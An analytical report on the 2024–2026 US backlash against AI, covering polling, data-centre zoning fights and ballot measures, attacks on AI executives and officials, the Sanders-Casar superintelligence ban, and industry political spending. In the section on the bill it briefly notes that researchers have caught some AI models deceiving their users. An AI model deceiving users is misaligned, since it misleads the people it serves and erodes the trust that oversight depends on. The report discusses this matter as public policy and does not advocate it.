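On 16 August 2026 Amodei answered his critics, accepting that the public had a negative view of AI but denying that warnings were the main reason. *5 posts tagged "ai-backlash"* (Willison, 2026) reprints the statement, in which Amodei called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He thought ordinary people suspected companies, governments and the tech industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over", and that the causes went back decades. He doubted that marketing could repair this and wrote that the way to win people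 over is to actually cure cancer rather than promise to.

Some evidence supports Amodei's explanation, though he has an obvious reason to prefer one that clears him. Distrust of technology companies began in the late 2010s, before most people had used a chatbot. Americans also distrust the government that would have to restrain those companies. And the party more concerned about AI changed when the presidency did. From 2021 to 2024, under Joe Biden, Republicans were consistently more worried than Democrats. By June 2026, under Trump, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. People's general tendency to distrust the country's direction when the other party runs it explains that switch better than anything about AI itself.

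Long-standing distrust of institutions helps explain why public opinion is low, but it explains the recent fall less well. Gallup's average confidence rating for 14 institutions barely changed in 2026 and remained near its record low, while the share of respondents with little or no confidence in technology companies rose by nine points.

### Lost work

If lost jobs are turning people against AI, opinion should have turned first among those who lost most, and to some extent it did. Payroll data show a shortfall in hiring among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, and none among older workers. Concern about AI has risen most among people under 30, while it has fallen among those aged 50 to 64. No other explanation accounts for this difference as well as lost jobs.

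In an August 2026 poll of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34, 27% believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI, according to Axios' *Youth poll*. The share who had lost jobs themselves could be much smaller. If each respondent had 50 acquaintances in mind and the cases were spread evenly, about 27% would know of one even if only one person in 160 had lost a job to AI. Across the whole American workforce, that rate would still come to about a million people, several times the number of job cuts that employers have attributed to AI. Some of the respondents' beliefs are probably wrong. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs the polling firm, said that young people were unhappy about nearly everything and that AI was "one faceless thing" to blame.

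Quinnipiac's poll gives a stronger reason to doubt that experience of job losses shaped people's expectations about AI and jobs. It found that 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers expected AI to reduce job opportunities. If experience shaped their views, the two groups should differ, because AI threatens office work more than manual work. Many people must be forming their views from the news or from general pessimism.

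People also worry about AI for reasons other than jobs. In the Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computers, while 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. In a July survey of closely contested congressional districts, the most worrying messages about AI were about children and rising prices, according to Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026).

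### A loud minority, or a useful panic?

Roser's five random samples show that hostile opinion of AI is the more common opinion offline too, which rules out the claim by some of AI's defenders that the backlash is a vocal minority made to look larger by social media. The internet may still have helped to spread hostility. Navigator found that 71% of people who actively follow the news were hearing negative stories about AI, compared with 60% of those who mostly come across news by accident. It also remains possible that most people dislike AI without caring very much. In Blue Rose's polling, AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues, though it had risen faster than any other.

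In a moral panic, as the sociologist Stanley Cohen described it, the press and the authorities exaggerate a threat, usually by demonising some marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that the panic over AI works the other way round, because the loudest alarm comes from the people who sell the product. A company that says its software could end civilisation is also advertising how powerful it is. Alarm can also lead to rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, and it draws attention away from power use, pollution and the treatment of workers.

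This is a plausible account of why executives might issue such warnings, but it explains public opinion less well. If the warnings had distracted people from ordinary harms, extinction should be near the top of their worries. In the Ipsos poll, 33% saw a high risk of extinction, about half the share who saw a high risk to jobs. The warnings have not obviously helped the companies either. According to Axios, the AI labs were in "full panic" by September 2026 about how much the public disliked them. The two authors are more persuasive when they argue that "AI" has no single meaning, which may be why voters disliked AI in one March poll but were evenly split on ChatGPT in another.

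### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test the explanations more directly than they have. In a survey experiment, one group could read Amodei's forecast of mass unemployment under his name, a second could read it attributed to an economist, a third could read it with no name attached, and a control group could read nothing. If the forecast itself makes people more hostile to AI, all three groups that read it should be more hostile than the control group. If distrust is the cause, the chief executive's name should affect hostility more than the forecast does.

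To test whether losing work turns people against AI, pollsters would have to question the same people repeatedly and record their occupations. If it does, graduates who can't find work in an occupation exposed to AI should turn against it, then soften once they find a job. If most people sour on AI regardless of what happens to them and their families, the cause lies elsewhere. Denmark would be a good place to run this test because its employment records already show which workplaces adopted AI.

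The same surveys could also ask about engineers. Respondents could read about the forty dismissed call-centre agents and divide 100 points of blame among the call centre's owner, the vendor, the vendor's engineers, the investors and the government. Researchers could then tell half of them that the engineers knew the client's target, and see whether the engineers' share of the blame rose.

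## Data centre fights, sabotage and violence, 2024–2026

Americans who distrusted AI had few ways to act on that distrust. They could not vote on what OpenAI released or on whether a company replaced its call-centre agents. But AI runs in data centres, and building one usually requires a local council's permission. Between 2024 and 2026, residents across the country used that requirement to delay or stop construction. A very small number of people turned to violence.

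### A rezoning fight in Virginia

One of the largest disputes was in Prince William County, Virginia, close to the world's biggest cluster of data centres. Landowners beside Manassas National Battlefield Park, a Civil War site, wanted to sell more than 2,000 acres to developers. County zoning did not allow data centres there, so two companies, QTS and Compass, asked the county to rezone the land for their $24.7 billion project, the Digital Gateway.

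In Virginia, a planning commission holds a public hearing on a rezoning request and gives advice, and then the elected board of supervisors holds its own hearing and votes. Residents objected to noise, strain on the power grid and damage to the environment and historic sites. A regional coalition of 41 organisations helped them, according to *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, the first report from Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition. In June 2023 the board's chair, who supported the Digital Gateway, lost her party's primary to a candidate who opposed it. The planning commission advised against the rezoning that November, but the outgoing board approved it in December by four votes to three, after a hearing that ran for more than 24 hours.

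Opponents then filed at least three lawsuits. A judge dismissed one in October 2024, and the plaintiffs appealed. In August 2025 a judge in another case ruled the rezoning void because the county had not properly advertised the hearing, and the developers appealed. Losing the vote or a single lawsuit may be enough to stop a project, although the developer can usually apply again.

Voters elsewhere removed officials who had supported data centres. In 2023 voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials over a $100 million project, and the new board cancelled it. In November 2024 Warrenton, Virginia, voted out every town councillor who had supported an Amazon data centre.

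By 2026, some local governments were restricting data centres pre-emptively. Harpersville, Alabama, imposed a six-month moratorium although it had received no proposals, and Independence County, Arkansas, banned new data centres until 2031 to protect its water supply, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026).

### Why people object

In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has not exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

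A month later Gallup asked another sample to give their reasons in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned data centres' use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth were worried about traffic and other effects on local life, and a similar share about costs such as higher electricity bills. Most of the others had concerns about AI itself. Gallup does not list lost jobs among the reasons, so anyone who mentioned them is probably in that last group. The supporters' main argument was new jobs, which 55% of them mentioned. Most of those jobs would be temporary, because data centres need many builders but few permanent staff.

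Fear of losing work could still lie behind some of the opposition to data centres, since people asked about a building will naturally talk about the building. But if lost work were driving the opposition, people under 30 should oppose data centres more than older people do, because their concern about AI has risen most and they have lost the most work in occupations exposed to AI. Gallup found no meaningful difference in opposition by age, education or income.

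Distrust of officials and companies probably matters more. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, quotes Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, as saying that people in rural Texas saw officials close their schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres. Ruddock puts the projected cost of the state's tax exemption at nearly $3.3 billion. Some developers also had local officials sign non-disclosure agreements, which gave residents good reason to think somebody was hiding something.

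Opposition to data centres seems to have grown quickly. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* surveyed more than 3,200 adults and found that 65% opposed a data centre nearby and about 20% supported one. Support was a little under half in national polls six months earlier, but those polls may have worded the question differently, which could explain part of the drop.

### How many projects have opponents stopped?

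Published counts range from nine to 75 projects in a quarter, and dollar totals from $64 billion to more than $150 billion. The most widely quoted counts come from Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. The table uses Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE*, *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* and *Q1 2026* report. The figure for the second quarter of 2026 comes from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The third-quarter figure comes from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026), which reports a count by another organisation, Relae.

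| Period | Who counted | Projects | Value | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2025 | Data Center Watch | – | $64bn | Blocked ($18bn) or delayed ($46bn) |
| April–June 2025 | Data Center Watch | 20 | $98bn | Blocked or delayed |
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | dozens | $152bn or $156bn | Blocked or delayed |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | at least 75 | $130bn | Blocked or delayed |
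| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 | $68bn | Blocked or delayed |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | 16 | $64bn | Cancelled |

The two $64 billion figures match by coincidence. Most of the confusion comes from the word "delayed". Data Center Watch counts a project as blocked if the authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it because of local opposition, and as delayed if opposition has disrupted the timetable but the developer is still trying to build. The Digital Gateway makes up more than half of the $46 billion in delayed projects in the first report. Relae counted only cancellations, so its 16 projects are closer to Data Center Watch's blocked category than to Data Center Watch's totals.

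The rows can't be added together either, because a project delayed in March may still be delayed in June, and the figure for all of 2025 includes its second quarter. That quarter had only 20 projects but nearly two-thirds of the year's value, because a few were very large. The first quarter of 2026 had almost four times as many projects as the second quarter of 2025 but only a third more value. Data Center Watch gives both totals for 2025 on the same page; the higher one is for projects whose value was public.

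Developers may bring back a blocked project at a new site or a smaller size. Tract withdrew a $14 billion plan in Arizona in May 2024 and announced a similar one nearby three months later. Data Center Watch treats these as separate projects, so the first remains on its list of blocked projects and accounts for more than three-quarters of their total value. In Henrico County, Virginia, DC Blox withdrew a plan for up to 195,000 square feet that residents had opposed, and returned with one for 65,000 square feet, further from homes.

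Opposition is also only one cause of delay, and Data Center Watch warns that power supply, infrastructure and the market matter too. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate had only nine cancelled projects in its database and found that more than a quarter of the 110 data centres due to open in 2025 were late. Many of those would have been late without any protests. 10a Labs also sells its reports to people worried about political risk, so it has a commercial reason to present the risk as large.

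Companies kept planning data centres faster than opponents could stop them. Construction Dive reports that the number of planned and operating projects in one industry database nearly tripled between March and August 2026. Opposition may be growing more slowly. Data Center Watch counted 396 opposition groups at the end of 2025, 833 three months later, and only 843 by the end of June (Fortune, 2026). The groups were already active in 49 states, so there were few new places left to organise.

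### The votes of 3 November 2026

On the day of the midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that 77% of voters across all the measures sided against data centres. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, said people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres.

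The 77% probably slightly overstates national opposition. Citizens put more than half of the measures on the ballot themselves, so many of these towns already had organised opponents. But the figure is close to Gallup's 71%, and towns as different as those in Kansas, Maine and California voted the same way.

These votes give people power over land, water and electricity but very little over jobs. If a town refuses a data centre, the company can build it in another state, and the software that answers a call centre's calls will run just as well there. A successful campaign may make computing slightly more expensive or slow it down, which could delay some job losses, but not by enough for anyone in the town to notice.

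### Attacks and threats in 2025 and 2026

On 6 April 2026 someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Less than a week earlier, Gibson had supported a data centre in his district, where residents were protesting about its effects on the environment and the neighbourhood. The note is the best evidence of the motive, which appears to have been opposition to the data centre.

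Four days later a man attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a firebomb. About an hour afterwards, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. According to the federal complaint, he told security staff that he meant to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had a manifesto warning of humanity's extinction by AI. Court filings also describe a list of names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors, which does not seem to have included ordinary engineers.

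Two days later, police arrested two people over gunfire near Altman's home, but it was unclear whether he was the target. In November 2025, OpenAI had told employees in San Francisco to shelter in place after a man threatened to attack staff at its offices. Of these incidents, that one most clearly threatened tech workers as a group.

In another case that April, prosecutors allege that Chamel Abdulkarim, a contractor's employee at a Kimberly-Clark warehouse in Ontario, California, set fire to the building and complained about his wages while filming it. The damage was estimated at $500 million. He is not reported to have mentioned AI, although warehouse work is highly exposed to automation. Because he complained about pay and allegedly attacked his own workplace, he seems closer to the machine breakers of 1811 than either of the men suspected of acting over AI.

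The Soufan Center, a security research group, warned in November 2025 that online threats to sabotage data centres had multiplied over the previous year. Most people who post such threats never act on them, so the number of posts is a poor measure of danger.

### Burned taxis and undermined software

Crowds have also attacked driverless cars. In February 2024 people celebrating the Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed and burned an empty taxi belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company. In June 2025 people protesting against immigration raids in Los Angeles burned several more, and some of them distrusted the cars' cameras. A driverless taxi is an easy target because it belongs to a famous company and has nobody inside to hurt, so these attacks are weak evidence of anger about drivers' jobs. The Teamsters union, which represents many drivers, has instead lobbied for laws that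 would keep a human operator in autonomous vehicles.

Resistance at work is quieter. In a 2025 survey by Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, 31% of employees admitted to undermining their employer's AI strategy. Writer counted refusing to use the tools, so the figure is better evidence of reluctance than of deliberate damage. It fits the Glassdoor reviews in which workers complained about having to use AI.

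Some workers have a stronger reason to resist. A call-centre agent whose corrections train software to do her job could make them carelessly to slow its learning. This would be hard to tell from tiredness. But an employer that noticed the poor work might dismiss her sooner, and customers would get wrong answers in the meantime.

### Conditions for political violence

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, has developed the most detailed account of how AI could lead to political violence. He asks whether AI creates the grievances that lead people to attack, whereas most research on AI and terrorism concerns how attackers might use AI.

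He groups these grievances under three headings. The first is the economic order, which covers lost jobs, concentrated wealth and the burdens data centres place on their neighbours. The second is the power of states and institutions, which covers surveillance, war and the failure to regulate. The third is people's social and personal lives, including the harm that chatbots have allegedly done to some users. He thinks two features of AI make these grievances worse.

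One is what he calls the accountability gap, in which no single person seems to have decided on the harm. It resembles the problem of many hands. An angry person may then target whoever or whatever is visible, such as a famous executive, a councillor or a building. The other is speed. In July he told an event in Washington that Americans had adopted AI far faster than the car, the telephone or the internet (The National, 2026). Retraining schemes, courts and regulators work slowly, so people may conclude that they have no legitimate remedy. He argues that this belief has historically been the most consistent condition for violence.

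He also expects attackers to turn to less protected people, such as local officials and researchers, as chief executives hire more guards. He says a disillusioned AI researcher might become violent, but he knows of no case.

Veilleux-Lepage presents his argument as an untested framework and doesn't claim that it predicts attacks. Hundreds of millions of people share the grievances he describes, but only a handful have acted on them, so grievance may be necessary for this kind of violence but cannot be enough to cause it. His examples come mostly from North America, Britain and Western Europe.

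The April attacks fit only part of the theory. Gibson was a visible local target, as Veilleux-Lepage would expect, but the accountability gap, in which nobody clearly made the decision, does not fit him or Altman. Gibson had publicly backed the project, and Altman runs the company that alarmed his alleged attacker. The gap better describes graduates who cannot find work and have no particular employer to blame, but so far they have not been the attackers.

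Opponents of data centres also had legitimate remedies, and were winning votes, lawsuits and recalls all over the country. An individual could still turn to violence because they see no other remedy, since someone who expects human extinction may think a zoning hearing is beside the point. Tech Policy Press goes further than Veilleux-Lepage and treats hostility to AI as a worldview that can produce violence by itself. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether that is right or whether a few troubled people chose a topical cause.

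Both Veilleux-Lepage and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warn against treating critics of AI as extremists. Their warning is sensible even if his theory turns out to be wrong. Most opponents of data centres worry about water and electricity bills, and police surveillance of their campaigns would confirm the suspicion that officials side with the companies.

### Comparison with 1811–1832

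The comparison between opponents of data centres and the Luddites is closer in some respects than in others.

The machine breakers mostly attacked equipment whose owners were cutting their wages or taking their work. A knitter at Arnold knew which hosier owned a frame, and a Kent labourer knew which farmer had hired a threshing machine. A data centre in Ohio may run software for thousands of employers in other states, so stopping it does not put pressure on any particular one. Its neighbours object to the effects of the building, and they have more in common with rural residents who fought canals, railways or power stations than with the machine breakers.

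The organisation differed even more. The Luddites were workmates and neighbours who acted in groups. In 2026 the organised opponents were peaceful and worked through homeowners' associations, environmental groups and lawyers, while Moreno-Gama and Abdulkarim are both accused of acting alone. A lone attacker can frighten people, but can't carry out the "collective bargaining by riot" that Hobsbawm described, because there is nobody to bargain with afterwards. The data centre campaigns do work as bargaining, because residents, like Hobsbawm's knitters, can put pressure on a company until it offers something better, as DC Blox did.

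Opponents in 2026 also had better alternatives to violence, such as ballot measures and lawsuits over rezonings. The knitters had no legal union, and most of them could not vote. Research on the Swing riots found a weaker link between threshing machines and riots where labourers had other ways to earn a living, which suggests that alternatives matter. But other work depends on the job market, and ballot measures and lawsuits will not supply it.

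People who live near a proposed data centre can oppose it by attending a hearing, voting or suing, but a call-centre agent who loses her job to software running in one usually can't contest her dismissal in any of these ways. Dockworkers and screenwriters won limits on automation and AI by striking, but few private-sector workers belong to a union.

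## Elections, laws and the industry's political influence, 2025–2026

Elections give workers a say in the laws on dismissal and AI. Democrats won control of the US Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026, after AI companies and their investors had spent tens of millions of dollars on the campaign. By then the industry's poor reputation was affecting which laws politicians proposed, how openly candidates sided with AI companies, and whether people believed those companies when they asked for regulation.

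### State bills and federal deadlock

Much of the industry wanted a single set of national rules to override state AI laws. In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an order cannot repeal a state law. New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

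State legislators responded quickly to anger about data centres. Alberto cites a count of more than 300 bills on data centres in over 30 states in the first six weeks of 2026. Bills to halt construction appeared in at least 14 states.

AI job losses have put less local pressure on politicians than factory closures did. Garekar (2026), in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, points out that AI job losses are spread across the country, while the closures devastated particular towns in the Midwest.

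### The Sanders–Casar bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Their short summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The second covers systems that can plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity".

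The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would permanently ban AI "superintelligence" and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction.

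These definitions are very broad. Existing models already outperform most people at many tasks, and researchers have caught some deceiving their users. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. However, companies would have to rely on the new department to read the definitions narrowly.

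Sanders and Casar had both warned of mass job losses. In an interview earlier in the year, Casar urged Democrats to become "AI populists" on the side of working people (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, Politico). But the summary of Sanders and Casar's bill contains nothing about jobs. A pause might delay further job losses by keeping models from improving, but it would leave today's software on sale, some of which can handle 40% of a call centre's calls.

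The penalties could apply to engineers as well as their employers. A company that broke the ban would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", and a person could get up to 20 years in prison. Their summary makes no exception for junior staff, so a researcher who knowingly trained a banned system could presumably go to prison. The offence would be building a dangerous system, regardless of its effect on jobs.

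Some AI workers supported Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence anyway. They included a safety researcher at OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who had also signed the employees' letter in July (Cappelletti, 2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors but did not endorse a ban.

The bill has not become law and had little chance in a Republican Congress. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar would have to introduce it again after January 2027. According to Reason, Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

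### Proposals aimed at lost jobs

Several other proposals deal directly with lost jobs. In November 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill to make large employers report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter, along with positions they had decided not to fill because of AI. Challenger's count of announced cuts leaves out those unfilled positions. The bill appears to have made no progress, since Cappelletti wrote in September 2026 that Congress had done little to rein in the industry.

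New York has tried a milder version since March 2025, when it added a box to its mass-layoff notice form for employers to tick if automation was a cause. No employer ticked it in the first few months. Companies that attribute layoffs to AI in press releases may be more careful on an official form, which is a reason to doubt some of their public claims. They may also fear that ticking the box would invite a lawsuit or a tax. A federal law would face the same problem unless inspectors could check the answers.

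Taxes on automation are further from becoming law. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wants to raise taxes on companies, on investment profits and on data centres and other AI infrastructure, so that the public shares in the gains. Dario Amodei has suggested a levy of about 3% on revenue from AI models.

In the call-centre example, a levy that small would do little. Applied to all $600,000 the owner pays for software, it would raise $18,000 a year, or $450 for each of the forty dismissed agents. It would not save their jobs, because the owner would still be almost $1 million a year better off without them. Keeping the agents would be cheaper only if the tax exceeded 160% of the software's price. A small levy can therefore pay for help only if it also collects money from the many customers who use AI without dismissing anyone.

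Aid to displaced workers has shrunk. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Garekar that the Trump administration had cut federal retraining programmes. The best-known American scheme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, covered people who lost jobs to foreign trade, so workers replaced by machines generally did not qualify. Congress let the scheme lapse in 2022. Retraining is the remedy people most often choose in surveys about automation, and distrust of the industry seems an unlikely obstacle to funding it, since the money would go to workers.

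Politicians on both the left and the right have shown interest in public ownership of AI companies. In June 2026 Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would pay for a public fund through a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The bill has not passed. The same month Garekar reported that Trump was preparing to discuss government stakes in AI firms with their leaders. A public fund would earn most when AI companies did well, so it could compensate displaced workers without requiring proof of what caused a particular layoff. But a government that owned a large part of OpenAI might hesitate to regulate it.

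Unions have achieved more through contracts than legislators have through bills. Politico's journalists won an arbitration case that forced the company to shut down two AI tools in May 2026, after the tools had produced reports full of errors. The Communications Workers of America won a contract that makes automated surveillance at work more transparent. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, wants employers to disclose their use of AI and guarantee that it will not lead to layoffs or pay cuts.

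### Critics on the left and right

Sanders spoke in September at a Washington conference on AI that Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, also attended. Many voters in both parties also want more government oversight of AI. Alberto cites a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults from August 2025, in which 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats wanted the government to test AI programs before their release. In a February 2026 survey that Garekar reports, majorities of both parties said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

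Members of Congress were more divided over AI than their voters. A Newsweek analysis from September rated every member from one, the most sceptical of AI, to five, the most enthusiastic (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Republicans in Congress also had to consider the position of Trump, who told the United Nations that month that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

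Critics on the left and right also disagree about who should regulate AI. In a Pew survey that Alberto cites, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. That gap probably reflects who was president. A Democrat who wants AI tested before release may not want Trump's appointees to test it, and Republicans may feel the same way when a Democrat is next in office. The alliance has been most effective at blocking proposals. In the 99–1 vote, senators could agree to leave state laws alone without agreeing on what those laws should require.

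### Amodei's plan and "regulatory capture"

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay proposing rules for the companies that build the most advanced AI. These companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic already follows some of these rules voluntarily.

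The response outside Anthropic was cool. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* on 2 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked for strict limits on the same day. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes VandeHei and Allen's column and adds that the companies may simply want to "block new competitors".

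Regulatory capture means that the rules for an industry end up serving the companies they were supposed to control. It can happen because complying with a rule often costs a large company about as much as a small one. If safety testing costs $20 million a year, a laboratory with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of it on testing, while a start-up with $50 million spends 40%. The start-up may give up, leaving the large laboratory with fewer competitors.

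Sacks made a more specific version of this objection in October, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said a draft bill written by Anthropic would cover any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and would eventually apply to most of Silicon Valley. He has a point about fixed thresholds. If a training run of that size costs $40 million today and the price of computing halves every two years, the same run would cost $5 million in six years, which many small companies could afford. Congress could avoid this by raising the threshold regularly or by exempting companies with low revenue, as New York's law does.

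The charge fits some parts of Amodei's November plan better than others. Risk assessments and outside testing impose fixed costs, which favour large companies. But the waiting period applies only to the leading laboratories and would give everyone behind them two or three months to catch up. It could still suit Anthropic if it stopped OpenAI or Google from pulling ahead. Sacks has his own interest in opposing the rules, because venture capitalists like him invest in the start-ups he thinks they would burden.

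Sacks had told AI companies in September to slow down if they were worried and to stop asking for anything in return, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He wanted product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products do, instead of advance approval. Neither approach would help the forty dismissed agents, because Amodei's five rules are about dangerous models and nobody could sue the vendor for a defect when its software did what the owner bought it to do.

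Sacks also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". For people who think the danger is exaggerated, self-interest is the obvious explanation for why companies would ask for limits. But critics who take the danger seriously were also suspicious of the companies' motives. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) quotes a supporter of the ban saying that "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" should not write their own rules. On the right, The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accused the companies of wanting exemption from competition law so that they could "form a cartel".

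Asking for limits does little to win over people who already distrust a company, because a cynical company might ask for them too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a company sincerely wants limits. A sincere company would ask for them nine times in ten, and a cynical one that saw an advantage would ask six times in ten. The request should then raise the listener's estimate only from 20% to 27%. Someone who started at 70% would rise to 78%, so the two listeners would remain about as far apart as before.

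Listeners would learn more from an action that put the company at a disadvantage. If a sincere company would slow down on its own half the time and a cynical one only one time in ten, seeing a company do so should raise the first listener's estimate of the chance that it is sincere from 20% to 56%. That is why Sacks's challenge was effective, even if he made it for his own reasons. But a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so even a sincere one may refuse and ask for a law instead.

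People's initial expectations of AI matter so much because they come from past experience with companies such as Facebook, and a well-drafted proposal from Anthropic cannot change that experience. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said that many Americans were not convinced they would be among AI's winners because of the history of technology over the past 20 years, according to The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026).

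### Politicians and their AI allies

Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that by October 2026 lawmakers and White House officials were privately or publicly treating AI leaders as a "monumental political liability". By contrast, Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, described Trump in September as enthusiastic about AI despite the public's dislike of it. Basu also thought agreement on federal rules that year was almost unimaginable.

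Candidates who faced voters in November were more careful. Jon Husted had welcomed data centres to Ohio as lieutenant governor, but as a senator he sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades the centres require. Groups sceptical of AI spent more against him than against any other candidate, and he lost to the Democrat Sherrod Brown.

Darline Graham, a Republican appointed in July to her late brother's Senate seat in South Carolina, openly supported data centres, saying in an August debate, "We need to build data centers." Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and put the nickname on a website. Andrews won 51.1% to 46.7% in a state that normally elects Republicans.

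In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) thought voters' anger about data centres had helped Democrats. That may be true of South Carolina, but Republicans also lost Senate races that year in Kansas, Iowa, Texas and Maine, where data centres were not the main story. Andrews also campaigned on the cost of living, health care and a war. The 40 local votes against data centres that day are better evidence of public opinion on them, because those votes did not also involve choosing a party.

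### What the industry spent

AI companies and investors paid for campaign advertising through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts its funding at $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the firm's founders.

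The rival Public First network wanted stronger safeguards, and its parent organisation received $40 million from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred the use of its donations in elections, though a restricted gift can free other money for campaigning. Amodei also personally gave $1 million.

Published totals for the industry's spending vary because they cover different things. The table uses figures from White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), and Sledge.

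| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250m | All cryptocurrency and AI super PACs | White |
| $170m | Cryptocurrency super PACs alone | White |
| $79m | AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate races | Stan |
| $50.7m | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | Sledge |
| About $10m | Leading the Future, general election only | Stan |

Most of the headline figure of $250 million is therefore cryptocurrency money. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, gave more than $400 million, though he had many political aims besides AI.

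The AI super PAC networks spent most heavily on the Manhattan congressional primary in which Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In an interview summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

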